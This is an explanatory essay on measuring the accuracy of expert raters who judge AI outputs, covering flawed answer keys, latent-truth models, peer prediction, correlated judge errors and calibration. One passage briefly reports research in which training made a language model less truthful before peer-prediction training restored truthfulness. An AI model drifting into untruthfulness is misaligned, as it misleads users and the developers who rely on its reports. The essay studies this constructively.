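A wrong answer in the key penalises raters for being right. In a 20-question exam of safe-or-unsafe judgments with a pass mark of 17, three wrong answers in the key reduce a 90% accurate rater's chance of passing from 87% to 26%, and a 75% accurate rater's from 23% to 5%. The more accurate rater is still more likely to pass, but most raters with 90% accuracy now fail.

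This error rate is realistic for difficult material. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for AI models made of 2,500 questions that specialists wrote. The organisers did not expect reviewers to verify answers that would take more than five minutes to check. In a later audit, the organisers estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers.

FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, reported a higher rate. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI to compare the chemistry and biology answers with published research, and judged about 29% incorrect or misleading. It then released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

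Part of the gap depends on how many experts must object for a disagreement to count. When Phan and colleagues reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, the disagreement rate was about 18%, or 25% if one expert's objection was enough. Even the lower rate is too high for an exam that decides whether someone keeps a job.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to repair the whole test. Outside experts checked each question and answer, several AI models attempted each question eight times, and a second group of experts weighed the evidence. Only 668 of the 2,500 items passed unchanged. For faulty items that seemed repairable, two teams independently proposed corrections and the researchers settled on a final version. They corrected 1,143 items and left 689 as uncertain.

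Some corrections affected only the explanation that came with the answer, so it does not follow that nearly three quarters of the original answers were wrong. Where the answer itself was faulty, the usual problem was that it was incorrect. One question concerned a technique for speeding up a language model, in which a draft model proposes words and the main model accepts or rejects them. It asked how often the main model would accept a proposal if both models were identical. The answer key gave "less than always", because of small rounding differences in the hardware. In theory the answer is "always", so an expert who knew the method would have lost the mark.

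Models' scores rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on items whose question or answer the researchers corrected. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 14% to 52%. The correction method probably produced some of this gain, because the researchers used disagreement between models and the answer key to find suspect items, and models helped propose corrections. Still, a test can badly underestimate people or models that know more than whoever wrote it.

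Humanity's Last Exam may have more wrong answer keys than an ordinary set of gold questions, because its organisers kept questions that leading models failed to answer correctly. If a question's key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer appears to fail. A developer could make the same mistake by keeping only the gold questions that many raters get wrong.

The best way to catch errors in the answer key is to have at least two experts answer every gold question without seeing the key, and to investigate any mismatch before using the question. Once raters have taken the test, the developer can look for questions that strong raters miss more often than weak ones, or on which several good raters independently give the same "wrong" answer. If the key turns out to be wrong, the developer needs to rescore everyone who answered that question.

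Some questions should not be used as gold questions. Zhai and colleagues could not settle most of the humanities and social science answers that had failed the first check, partly because they had decided not to attempt repairs in fields where answers are hard to verify. Legal questions may have the same problem. It is clear whether a contract contains a termination clause, but there may be no clear answer to whether the clause is well drafted.

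### Easy, outdated and leaked questions

Easy gold questions make raters look better than they are. If 80% of the questions are so easy that everyone gets them right, a rater who gets only half of the difficult ones right still scores 90%. Developers can replace some of the easy questions with real cases that competent raters have misjudged, after checking the answer keys for those cases with particular care. They can also report scores for easy and difficult questions separately.

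Answer keys also go out of date when a court overturns a ruling or a new clinical trial changes the recommended treatment. Phan and colleagues therefore asked for law questions to be tied to a particular time. A developer can record a date and source for each key, schedule a review, and withdraw the question as soon as the source changes.

When Qure.ai adds a gold question (one with a trusted answer) to a rater's batch, it saves a fixed copy of that answer. A doctor who later edits the original therefore can't silently change a score already issued. This works well for small edits, but if the saved answer was wrong from the start, the rater is left with an unfair score. The developer should then keep the old answer as a record and correct the score openly.

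Raters may also recognise gold questions or share the answers. At six gold questions a day, one annotator would use up a bank of 100 in less than 17 working days, and repeats after that would partly test memory. The developer needs a steady supply of new questions and a limit on how often it uses each one. It can also compare scores on old and new questions of similar difficulty, since a large gap suggests a leak. Phan and colleagues kept some of their questions private for a similar reason. Published benchmarks make poor gold questions because raters can look up the answers.

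### When a rater has good reason to disagree

Sometimes the answer key and a rater's conflicting answer are both defensible. Zou and colleagues had five people score an AI answer about whether a US firearms agency violated Americans' rights. The scores were 9, 1, 6, 5 and 4. The person who gave it 9 thought it expressed one side's case clearly, while the person who gave it 1 objected that it presented a disputed political view as fact.

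Both raters would have failed this if it had been a gold question with a reference score of 5. The second rater's objection is strong, and a developer that wanted neutral answers would be foolish to lose that person. Zou and colleagues deliberately recruited people with diverse views, so if they used their own scores as the reference for gold questions, they could lose some of that diversity.

Developers can reduce this risk by using gold questions only where informed experts would agree on the answer, or by accepting every answer that experts consider reasonable. Raters should also be able to explain a disputed answer and have someone who did not write the answer key review it. Qure.ai lets annotators say they are unsure, since people without that option may invent an answer. On a gold question about a dangerous drug dose, though, "unsure" should count as a request for a second opinion,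 and a rater who chooses it every time has not shown that they can recognise the danger.

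## How can raters be scored when nobody has the answer?

Gold questions need a trusted answer, and much expert work has none. A developer can still learn something about its raters from the pattern of their judgments. Each method relies on an assumption instead of an answer key, most often that raters make mistakes independently.

### The Dawid-Skene model

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for combining clinicians' judgments of the same patients. It treats the true answer to each case as unknown and estimates it together with every rater's error rates. When raters label answers safe or unsafe, the method has four steps:

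1. Take the share of raters who called each answer unsafe as a first estimate of the probability that it is unsafe.
2. Estimate each rater's sensitivity and specificity as if those probabilities were correct.
3. Re-estimate the probabilities, giving more weight to the raters who now look accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For step 2, suppose four answers currently have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5 of being unsafe, and a rater flagged the first three. The expected number of unsafe answers is the sum of all four probabilities, 2.5. The three flagged answers account for 2.0 of that, so the rater's estimated sensitivity is 2.0 / 2.5, or 80%.

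Step 3 applies Bayes' rule. Suppose half of all answers are unsafe. A rater who is 95% accurate calls an answer unsafe, and two raters who are 65% accurate call it safe:

- If the answer is unsafe, the chance of these ratings is 0.95 × 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.116.
- If it is safe, the chance is 0.05 × 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.021.

The probability that the answer is unsafe is 0.116 / (0.116 + 0.021), or about 85%, even though the majority called it safe. It would take five of the weaker raters to outweigh the strong one. The result also depends on how common unsafe answers are. If only 5% were unsafe, the same three ratings would give a probability of 22%.

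It may seem odd that anyone can learn a rater's accuracy without knowing a single answer. The information comes from how often raters agree. If two raters make independent errors and are equally accurate on safe and unsafe answers, then

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are their accuracies. In the example, the strong rater would agree with each weak one 63.5% of the time, and the weak ones would agree with each other 54.5% of the time. Three raters give three such equations with three unknowns, and the solution is 95%, 65% and 65%. Two raters give only one equation, which isn't enough.

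The equations have a second solution, in which the raters are 5%, 35% and 35% accurate. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) confirms that three informative, independent raters are enough in general, provided at least one is assumed to be better than chance. The raters must also judge many of the same cases. With 100 shared cases, luck alone can move an agreement rate by ten percentage points, which is more than the 4.5-point difference between 54.5% and a coin toss.

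Dawid-Skene works well when its assumptions hold. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated 1,500 cases and 12 raters with independent errors. Five raters were 85 to 97% accurate, five were 58 to 72%, and two were usually wrong. Dawid-Skene recovered the true answers six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote did. Without the two bad raters, the difference was 3.0 to 3.5 points.

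The simulation also tested a simpler rule that gives raters more weight each time they agree with the consensus, up to a limit. The typical expert and the typical mediocre rater ended with the same weight, because both agreed with the consensus more often than not. A developer that ranks raters by agreement with the majority could also fail to distinguish experts from mediocre raters.

Preference data from ordinary users poses a harder problem, because each user judges answers to a different question. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose always showing answers from two models, one of them known to be better. A careful user should favour the better model more often than a careless one does:

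P(user prefers the better model) = ½ + η(μ − ½)

Here η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1, and μ is how often a fully attentive user would prefer the better model. The two are hard to separate because a user who chooses the better model 60% of the time could be fully attentive (η = 1, μ = 0.6) or barely attentive (η = 0.2, μ = 1).

Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few tens of samples to estimate μ. That seems too few. With 50 samples and a true μ of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.46 to 0.74, which includes 0.5. When μ is 0.5, the two models are equally good and the method can't measure attentiveness.

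Dawid-Skene also assumes that a rater is equally likely to make a mistake on every case with the same true answer. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes a variant called GLAD that gives each case its own difficulty. The chance of a correct label is 1 / (1 + e^−αβ), where α is the rater's ability and β is how easy the case is. A rater with an ability of 2 would be right 88% of the time when β is 1 but only 62% of the time when β is 0.25.

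### Many-facet Rasch and item response models

Dawid-Skene suits labels. For scores, a developer usually wants to know whether a low average comes from a harsh rater or from bad answers. Examination boards have the same problem with essays, and the many-facet Rasch model is one of their standard tools. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits it to ratings of summaries, using a formula equivalent to this one:

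log(P(score k) / P(score k − 1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

The left side is the log-odds that a rater gives a score of k instead of the score just below. θ is the quality of the answer, δ is how demanding the criterion is, ρ is the rater's severity, and τₖ is how hard it is to reach score k from the one below.

Suppose lawyers score memos from 1 to 4 on several equally demanding criteria (δ = 0), with thresholds of −2, 0 and 2. A harsh lawyer has a severity of 1 and an average lawyer has a severity of 0. If the harsh lawyer's scores for a memo average 2.5, the model estimates the memo's quality at 1 and predicts an average score of 3.0 from the average lawyer. A memo that averaged 3.4 from the harsh lawyer would rise only to 3.7, because scores can't exceed 4. Adding half a point to all of the harsh lawyer's scores would therefore overcorrect the best memos.

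The model can separate a rater's severity from an answer's quality only if raters share cases, directly or through a chain of other raters. If dermatologists rate only skin questions and cardiologists rate only heart questions, their scores can't show whether the dermatologists are harsher or the skin answers are worse.

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the model to 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had collected for research on news summaries. Fifteen trained raters had scored the work of 19 summarisers, mostly AI models, from 1 to 7. T5 had the highest raw average among the AI models. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the summaries written by people. Harsh raters had scored one of these two models, and one of those raters also tended to stick to the middle of the scale.

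It is hard to know whether the new ranking is better. The researchers fitted the model to each summariser separately and could not estimate one version covering all of them. With separate fits, a poor summariser and an unusually harsh set of raters can look alike. The researchers call the work a proof of concept, which seems right.

They also suggest flagging raters whose severity falls in the top or bottom 2.5% of the panel. This is a reasonable way to choose whom to check first, but it would flag about 5% of any large panel, however good its raters are.

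Adjusting for severity also helps little when raters are about equally severe, as in HealthBench. It is most useful when only a few raters score each model's answers, since one harsh rater could then decide a comparison. Even then, a developer should check the harsh rater's reasons before adjusting, because the adjustment would wrongly raise low scores that reflect real errors the other raters missed.

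Related models from item response theory also let criteria differ in how sharply they separate good work from bad. The two-parameter version is:

P(answer meets the criterion) = 1 / (1 + e^−γ(θ − β))

Here θ is the quality of the answer, β is the difficulty of the criterion, and γ is how steeply the chance of meeting it rises with quality. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) used this formula to put an AI judge's scores for search results on one scale. The judge had ranked documents well within each search, but its scores weren't comparable across searches. The adjustment raised the correlation, across searches, between the judge's average score and the average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795. The human annotators graded without seeing the judge's scores, so this is better evidence than a changed ranking, though it concerns an AI judge and not expert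 raters.

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) fitted Rasch models to hate speech ratings by nine language models and found that the language models differed systematically from people in severity and use of the scale.

### The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index

The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a way to assess an expert without using anyone else's judgments. They reasoned that an expert should give different ratings to different cases and the same rating to the same case. Their index, which builds on an idea from the statistician William Cochran, divides the first quality by failure at the second:

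CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

Discrimination is the variance of the rater's average scores for different cases, multiplied by the number of times the rater scored each case. Inconsistency is the average variance of repeated scores for the same case. A rater who scores at random gets an index of about 1.

In the table, three doctors score how dangerous three answers are, from 0 to 10, on two occasions.

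| | Dangerous answer | Doubtful answer | Safe answer | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 8, 10 | 4, 6 | 0, 2 | 16 |
| Second doctor | 5, 6 | 6, 5 | 5, 6 | 0 |
| Third doctor | 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 9, 10 | 64 |

The index correctly flags the second doctor, who doesn't distinguish between the answers. But the third doctor gets the highest score despite having everything backwards, because the index measures only how consistently a rater separates cases. In a less extreme case, a lawyer who reliably rates long memos high and short ones low would also have an excellent index, regardless of the memos' content.

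A low index is therefore more informative than a high one. The index also depends on which cases are scored. Anyone can tell a fatal overdose from a harmless typo, so raters can be compared only if they scored the same cases. Finally, the index assumes that raters don't remember their first scores.

Removing inconsistent raters can also shift the average rating. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out highly inconsistent raters, mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent raters leaned in one direction, since purely random inconsistency would have left the average roughly unchanged. Their inconsistency does not show whether the remaining raters were closer to the truth.

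### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

The methods so far take ratings as given. Economists have asked how to pay people so that they report what they really think, even when nobody can check.

Paying raters for agreeing with a colleague is a poor solution. Suppose the raters are doctors, 5% of answers are unsafe, and every doctor is 90% accurate. A doctor who thinks an answer is unsafe should expect a colleague to flag it only 36% of the time, since most answers that look unsafe to one doctor are actually safe. Calling the answer safe would earn the payment 64% of the time, so the doctor has an incentive to hide the warnings the developer is paying for.

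Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, pays raters for how much their report helps to predict a colleague's. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use this version:

payment = log P(colleague's report, given yours) − log P(colleague's report)

In the example, doctors flag 14% of answers overall, which gives these payments:

| | Colleague flags | Colleague approves |
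|---|---|---|
| You flag | 0.94 | −0.29 |
| You approve | −0.29 | 0.04 |

Agreeing on a rare report now earns a far higher score than agreeing on a common one. A doctor who thinks an answer is unsafe expects to gain 0.15 by flagging it and to lose 0.08 by approving it. A doctor who thinks it is safe does better by approving it. Reporting honestly is therefore the best strategy in both cases, as long as the colleague is also honest.

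That last condition is a serious weakness. If the payments are fixed in advance, two doctors can earn 0.94 every time by flagging everything. The developer can stop this by recalculating the probabilities from the doctors' actual reports, because a report that never changes doesn't help predict the other doctor's report. But the doctors could agree to flag every long answer. If half the answers are long, each report would predict the other perfectly and earn 0.69, compared with an average of about 0.03 for honest work.

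Qiu and colleagues prove that honest reporting scores at least as well as any other stable strategy, but their proof assumes that raters base their reports only on their own private judgments. Everyone can see an answer's length, so the proof doesn't cover raters who base their reports on it. The basic theorem also assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how likely each report is. Qiu and colleagues show that they can relax this assumption for a large, varied pool, but a panel of three cardiologists is neither large nor varied.

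Researchers tested peer prediction on language models. After training had made an eight-billion-parameter model less truthful, further training on peer-prediction scores recovered most of the lost truthfulness, even when a model about 60 times smaller supplied the probabilities. This is encouraging for training models, but it is little evidence that the method would work with paid experts, who may not understand the payment rule or may talk to one another.

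The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, doesn't need the developer to know any probabilities. Each rater gives an answer and also predicts what share of colleagues will give each answer. Raters earn points for accurate predictions and for choosing an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

information score = log(actual share / predicted share)

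If 30% of raters call an answer unsafe and the group predicted 15%, "unsafe" scores 0.69. "Safe" scores −0.19, because 70% chose it and the group predicted 85%. The incentive to answer honestly relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes an answer is unsafe will usually expect that view to be more common than the group predicts, and so will expect an honest answer to score best.

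A related rule, from Prelec, Seung and McCoy in 2017, selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted, so it can find the correct answer even when only a minority gives it. In the CVSS study, 112 security professionals misread what "availability" covers and 74 read it correctly. Suppose those who were wrong expected 80% of colleagues to agree with them, while those who were right knew the mistake was common and expected 60% to make it. The average prediction for the wrong answer would be 72%, but only 60% of these professionals gave it. The correct answer would therefore be more popular than predicted, and the rule would select it.

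This works only if the people who are right know that others are likely to be wrong. It also requires a second question on every case and enough raters to make the shares meaningful, so expert panels of two or three are too small.

### Errors that raters share

All of these methods except the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index compare raters with one another, so shared mistakes can distort the scores. Dawid-Skene makes the strictest assumption, that raters' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) points out that this essentially requires errors to come from slips or inattention, not from biases related to the content. Experts who trained from the same textbook or follow the same outdated guideline will often violate this assumption.

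Scoring raters by their agreement could fail completely if some of them share an AI tool. Suppose three doctors copy the verdict of an assistant that is 80% accurate, and a fourth works alone and is 95% accurate. The three always agree, so Dawid-Skene rates them as 100% accurate. It rates the fourth, who is the best, as only 77% accurate, because that is how often the fourth agrees with the others (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05). Peer prediction would also pay the three more, and a Rasch model would treat their shared opinion as the true quality of the answers.

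The best measurements of this problem come from AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge 1,000 items from each of several datasets, then measured how strongly their errors were correlated. The number of independent votes they were worth is:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. In the main test φ was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2, independent votes. The table shows how often different ways of combining the judges' votes gave the correct answer.

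| | Does one sentence follow from another? | Which explanation fits better? | Which AI answer is better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Expected from a majority of independent judges | 94.0% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

Dawid-Skene barely differed from a majority vote, though it had led by several points in the simulation with independent errors. Unanimity was also much weaker evidence than it looked. In the first test, the nine judges were wrong on 9.1% of the items they all agreed on, while independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

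The first two tests used the majority view of 100 human annotators as the reference standard, so some answers marked as errors may have been reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. The third test used preference pairs with fixed answers and showed the same problem.

The human annotators were less alike than the models. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. The estimate treats annotators as interchangeable, so it captures the effect of hard cases but misses groups of annotators who share a habit. The annotators were also not experts, who may have more training in common.

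Better statistics can recover part of the loss. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) use models that allow judges' votes to depend on one another. With six AI judges, their best model was right on 90% of relevance judgments, against 82% for a weighted vote that assumed independence. The figures were 79% against 72% for toxic comments and 68% against 61% for summaries. The researchers also construct an example with three judges in which a method that assumes independence assigns 97% probability to an answer whose true probability is 4%, even when each judge's exact error rates are known.

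The gains are worthwhile, but the method learned from between 1,000 and 3,000 cases that all six judges had voted on, and few expert panels rate that many shared cases. And if every judge makes the same mistake every time, their votes look the same as if they were all correct, so no model of the votes can detect the mistake.

Asking the same kind of rater again doesn't help either. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, examined repeated AI judgments on LLMBar, a test that includes pairs of answers designed to mislead judges. Later judgments supported the first choice 68.8% of the time when it was right and 68.5% of the time when it was wrong, so their support was almost no evidence that the choice was right. A developer who treated each supporting judgment as independent evidence from a 69% accurate rater would, after five in a row, mistakenly raise its confidence in the first choice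 from 50% to 98%.

In another experiment, the same researchers gave AI reviewers background notes that were sometimes false. One note misdated the publication of *The Hobbit* by a day, and two reviewers in succession endorsed the wrong label. A third system, which hadn't seen the note and looked up the evidence itself, corrected the label. Across 40 claims, the method that assumed reviewers were independent made one error, and the method that allowed for shared bias made none. That difference is too small to prove much, but the example shows why one check from a separate source can be more useful than several from the same source.

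Research on human experts has mostly had a different aim. *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers* (Kelly, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) models the correlations between experts in two medical classification tasks to predict the panel's majority verdict while consulting fewer of its members. This can save a hospital money, but the method treats the majority verdict as correct by definition, so it can't show whether the experts share an error.

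A developer that uses any of these methods on experts should therefore record what its raters have in common, including where they trained, which guidelines they follow and whether they use an AI tool. It should also have some cases rated by people who share none of these traits. If it has even a few gold questions, it can build them into the model. *VGGSounder* (2025) did this by fixing the known answers before running Dawid-Skene on the rest.

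## Do raters know when they are likely to be wrong?

A developer can also ask raters how sure they are of each judgment. If a doctor is unsure mostly about the cases they get wrong, the developer can send those cases to somebody else. Otherwise, the doctor's confident judgments deserve no more trust than the hesitant ones. Developers can test this by asking raters how sure they are on gold questions, where the correct answers are already known.

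### Comparing claimed and actual accuracy

The rater gives a probability with every judgment, such as "unsafe, 80% sure". The developer groups the judgments by claimed confidence and works out how often the rater was right in each group. On a yes-or-no question the scale should start at 50%, because anyone less sure than that should give the other answer. A rater might produce these results:

| Claimed confidence | Judgments | Right | Actual accuracy |
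|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 80% | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| 95% | 30 | 24 | 80% |

This rater states an average confidence of 78.5% but is right 70% of the time, so the rater is overconfident by 8.5 percentage points. The confidence ratings are still useful because accuracy rises with confidence. *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, a review of 77 studies by Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, uses the term "resolution" for this relationship between confidence and accuracy. Researchers often measure it as the difference in confidence between right and wrong judgments.

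Accuracy measured on a small group of answers can be misleading. A rater who is right 90% of the time has about a 7% chance of getting seven or fewer right out of ten.

The Brier score puts the whole comparison into one number:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the claimed probability of being right, and o is 1 if the rater was right and 0 if not. A lower score is better. Suppose a rater claims 90% confidence on 20 cases and is right on 14. Each correct judgment adds 0.01 and each error adds 0.81, for a total of 5.0, which divided by 20 gives a score of 0.25. A rater who said 50% every time without reading the cases would also score 0.25. If the first rater had claimed 70%, which was their actual accuracy, they would have scored 0.21.

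The extra 0.04 is the square of the exaggeration (0.2²). Any misreport raises the expected penalty in the same way, so a rater who wants the best expected score should always report their real confidence. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, call the rule "incentive-compatible" for this reason. A rule that penalized raters by the plain difference between p and o would reward exaggeration, because a rater who was 70% sure would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for saying so but only 0.30 for claiming certainty.

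The Brier score also depends on how hard the cases are. A rater who is right on 95% of easy cases and always reports 95% confidence scores about 0.05 without distinguishing doubtful cases from clear ones. Developers should therefore compare raters only on the same cases.

### How well experts judge their own accuracy

Doctors' confidence often falls only slightly when a case gets harder. When 118 American internists diagnosed four written cases, they were right on 55.3% of the easier ones and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. That drop is far too small on any reading of the scale, even though a rating of 6.4 doesn't exactly mean a 64% chance of being right. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* suggests that this happens because doctors need the same knowledge to notice a doubtful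 diagnosis as to make a correct one.

Aiyer and colleagues found that clinicians' calibration didn't always improve with experience, although experienced clinicians seemed better at recognising complex cases and lowering their confidence. Some studies found underconfidence, including among trainees.

Extra detail can also inflate confidence. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* describes an experiment by Oskamp, who gave clinicians more and more information about a single patient. Their confidence rose substantially, but their accuracy improved only modestly. A long, detailed AI answer might affect raters the same way.

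Confidence is a poor guide to which doctors are most accurate. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, residents' average confidence explained only 3% of the variation in their average accuracy. Confidence is a better guide to which of a doctor's own diagnoses are likely to be right. In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) asked 69 trainee general practitioners to diagnose 12 cases. Their confidence averaged 6.2 out of 9 when they were right and 5.2 when they were wrong.

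Experts can do much worse when they have a stake in the outcome. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (Benjamin, Hey and colleagues, 2022) asked the leaders of clinical trials to forecast their own trials. On average they gave a 72.2% chance of finishing on time, but only 13.4% of the trials did. Their Brier score on that question was 0.52, while always predicting the historical rate would have scored 0.14. Only about one in six of those invited replied. Most AI raters have less reason for wishful thinking, but a rater who helped build the model or wrote the answer being judged might be in a similar position.

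### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model uses tests like these to decide how much each member of an expert panel should count. Organisers use it to estimate quantities that nobody can yet measure, and it has four steps:

1. The experts answer seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each quantity they give a low, a middle and a high value, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.
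2. The organiser gives each expert a calibration score. Over many questions, 5% of the true values should fall below the low value, 45% between low and middle, 45% between middle and high, and 5% above the high value. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss these shares by at least as much through bad luck.
3. An information score rewards narrow ranges, measured against the spread of the whole panel's answers.
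4. The organiser multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, drops anyone whose calibration score is too low, and combines the panel's answers to the real questions.

The table shows three invented experts who have each answered ten seed questions, before the organiser drops anyone.

| | First expert | Second expert | Third expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values in each band, from lowest to highest | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
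| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Product | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.003 |
| Share of the weight | 52% | 47% | Under 1% |

The third expert gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true values fell outside them, whereas a calibrated expert would expect only one to do so. The second expert is less well calibrated than the first but makes up for most of the difference by being more precise.

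Real panels vary even more. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) analysed 33 studies and found that the best expert's calibration score was typically hundreds of thousands of times the worst's. Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reports that under a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate.

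Colson and Cooke calculated the weights from 80% of the seed questions in each study and tested them on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. The weighted panel beat a panel with equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand.

However, the weighted panels won because they were more precise. Their ranges were about twice as informative, but they scored only about three quarters as high on calibration as the equally weighted panels. A developer who fears false reassurance may not want to give up calibration for precision. The individual tests were also weak, because studies most often had ten seed questions, which left only two for each test.

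An earlier test by Clemen left out one seed question at a time and found no significant advantage for weighting, although weighting did better in nine of 14 studies. Colson and Cooke object that this method is biased against weighting, and their coin example is convincing. Two experts put the chance of heads at 80% and 20%. The coin has landed equally often on each side, so the experts get equal weight and the panel's combined forecast is 50%. Leaving out one tail makes the first expert score four times as well as the second, which lowers the panel's forecast for tails to 32%. The tester then scores that forecast against the omitted tail.

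Asking experts for ranges may matter more than weighting experts by their performance. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) used data from 530 experts to compare several ways of getting a single best estimate from a panel. Combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights improved on combining their middle values by 46%, and performance weights raised the improvement to 65%. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) adds that some experts' best guesses are so extreme that averaging more of them may not produce a stable answer.

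The main criticism of the model is that seed questions may not resemble the real ones. Cross-validation can't test this, because it only compares seed questions with other seed questions, and organisers rarely learn the answers to the real ones. There is some evidence that calibration carries over from one kind of question to another. *I Know I Know It, I Know I Saw It* (Bornstein and Zickafoose, 1999) found that people who were overconfident about general knowledge also tended to be overconfident about what they had witnessed. But a tendency across a group of people is a weak basis for giving nearly all the weight to one cardiologist's answers.

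Developers can reduce this problem by drawing seed questions from ordinary work and establishing the answers afterwards, but they will still have no good seed questions for a danger that nobody has seen before.

### Does calibration training last or transfer?

The best evidence that training has lasting benefits comes from a forecasting tournament in which 2,860 people predicted world events over three years. Moore and colleagues found that an hour of training halved forecasters' overconfidence over the following year. The absolute gain was small because the forecasters were already well calibrated, with an average overconfidence of only three percentage points. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that similar training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% in each of four years.

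Elsewhere, training often lowers confidence without improving resolution. In Kelly and Mandel's *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, 70 Canadian analysts took a commercial course lasting three to four hours. Their average bias fell from 21 percentage points of overconfidence to 1, but this average combined two kinds of question. After the course, the analysts were less overconfident when estimating ranges but more underconfident on true-or-false questions. Improvement on one task didn't predict improvement on the other. The study had no untrained group, but a course that taught people to recognise their own errors should have helped with both.

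Feedback can have the same effect. Kuhn and colleagues showed half of their trainees the correct diagnosis after each case. The feedback did not improve calibration. Trainees who received it were less confident than the others when they were right (5.9 against 6.5 out of 9) but almost as confident when they were wrong (5.1 against 5.3), so their confidence was a slightly worse guide to their errors. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, found that feedback on performance reduced overconfidence but did not help people separate right answers from wrong ones.

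It is also doubtful that calibration training transfers between subjects. Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019), in *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, trained petroleum engineering students on general knowledge. The students gave ranges they were 80% sure contained the answer. Before training, 42% of the ranges contained it, and afterwards 59% did. On petroleum engineering questions, only 50% of the trained students' ranges did, about the same as for untrained students. *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* is more encouraging, because eight sessions of feedback on a visual task also improved calibration on a memory task. But both tasks are very different from checking a treatment plan.

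A developer should therefore train raters on the material they will judge, and test them on new cases some months later. It can also adjust the raters' stated confidence. If a rater has been right 80% of the time when saying "95%", the developer can record 80%. For the rater in the first table, corrections like this would improve the Brier score from 0.215 to 0.204. They would fail if the cases became harder and the rater's confidence didn't fall to match.

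### Acting on doubt

The simplest way to use raters' doubt is to let them answer "I cannot judge this". Google's contractor took away a similar option when it told raters to stop skipping specialist prompts. The developer should ask for a reason, because a case beyond the rater's expertise needs a specialist, but even a specialist may be unable to judge a case that lacks information.

The benefit of letting raters pass on judgments depends on their resolution. If the rater in the first table passed on the 30 least confident judgments, accuracy on the rest would rise from 70% to 74%. Keeping only the most confident group would raise it to 80%, but somebody else would have to judge the other 70% of the items. To check whether a rater is too cautious, the developer can ask for a best guess on gold questions that the rater has declined. A rater whose guesses are nearly always right could answer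 more of them.

Raters can't be the only ones who decide when to call for help. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, residents wanted to consult another resource in 68% of the cases they got wrong, but also in 59% of those they got right. A developer should therefore also send a random sample of confident judgments for a second opinion.

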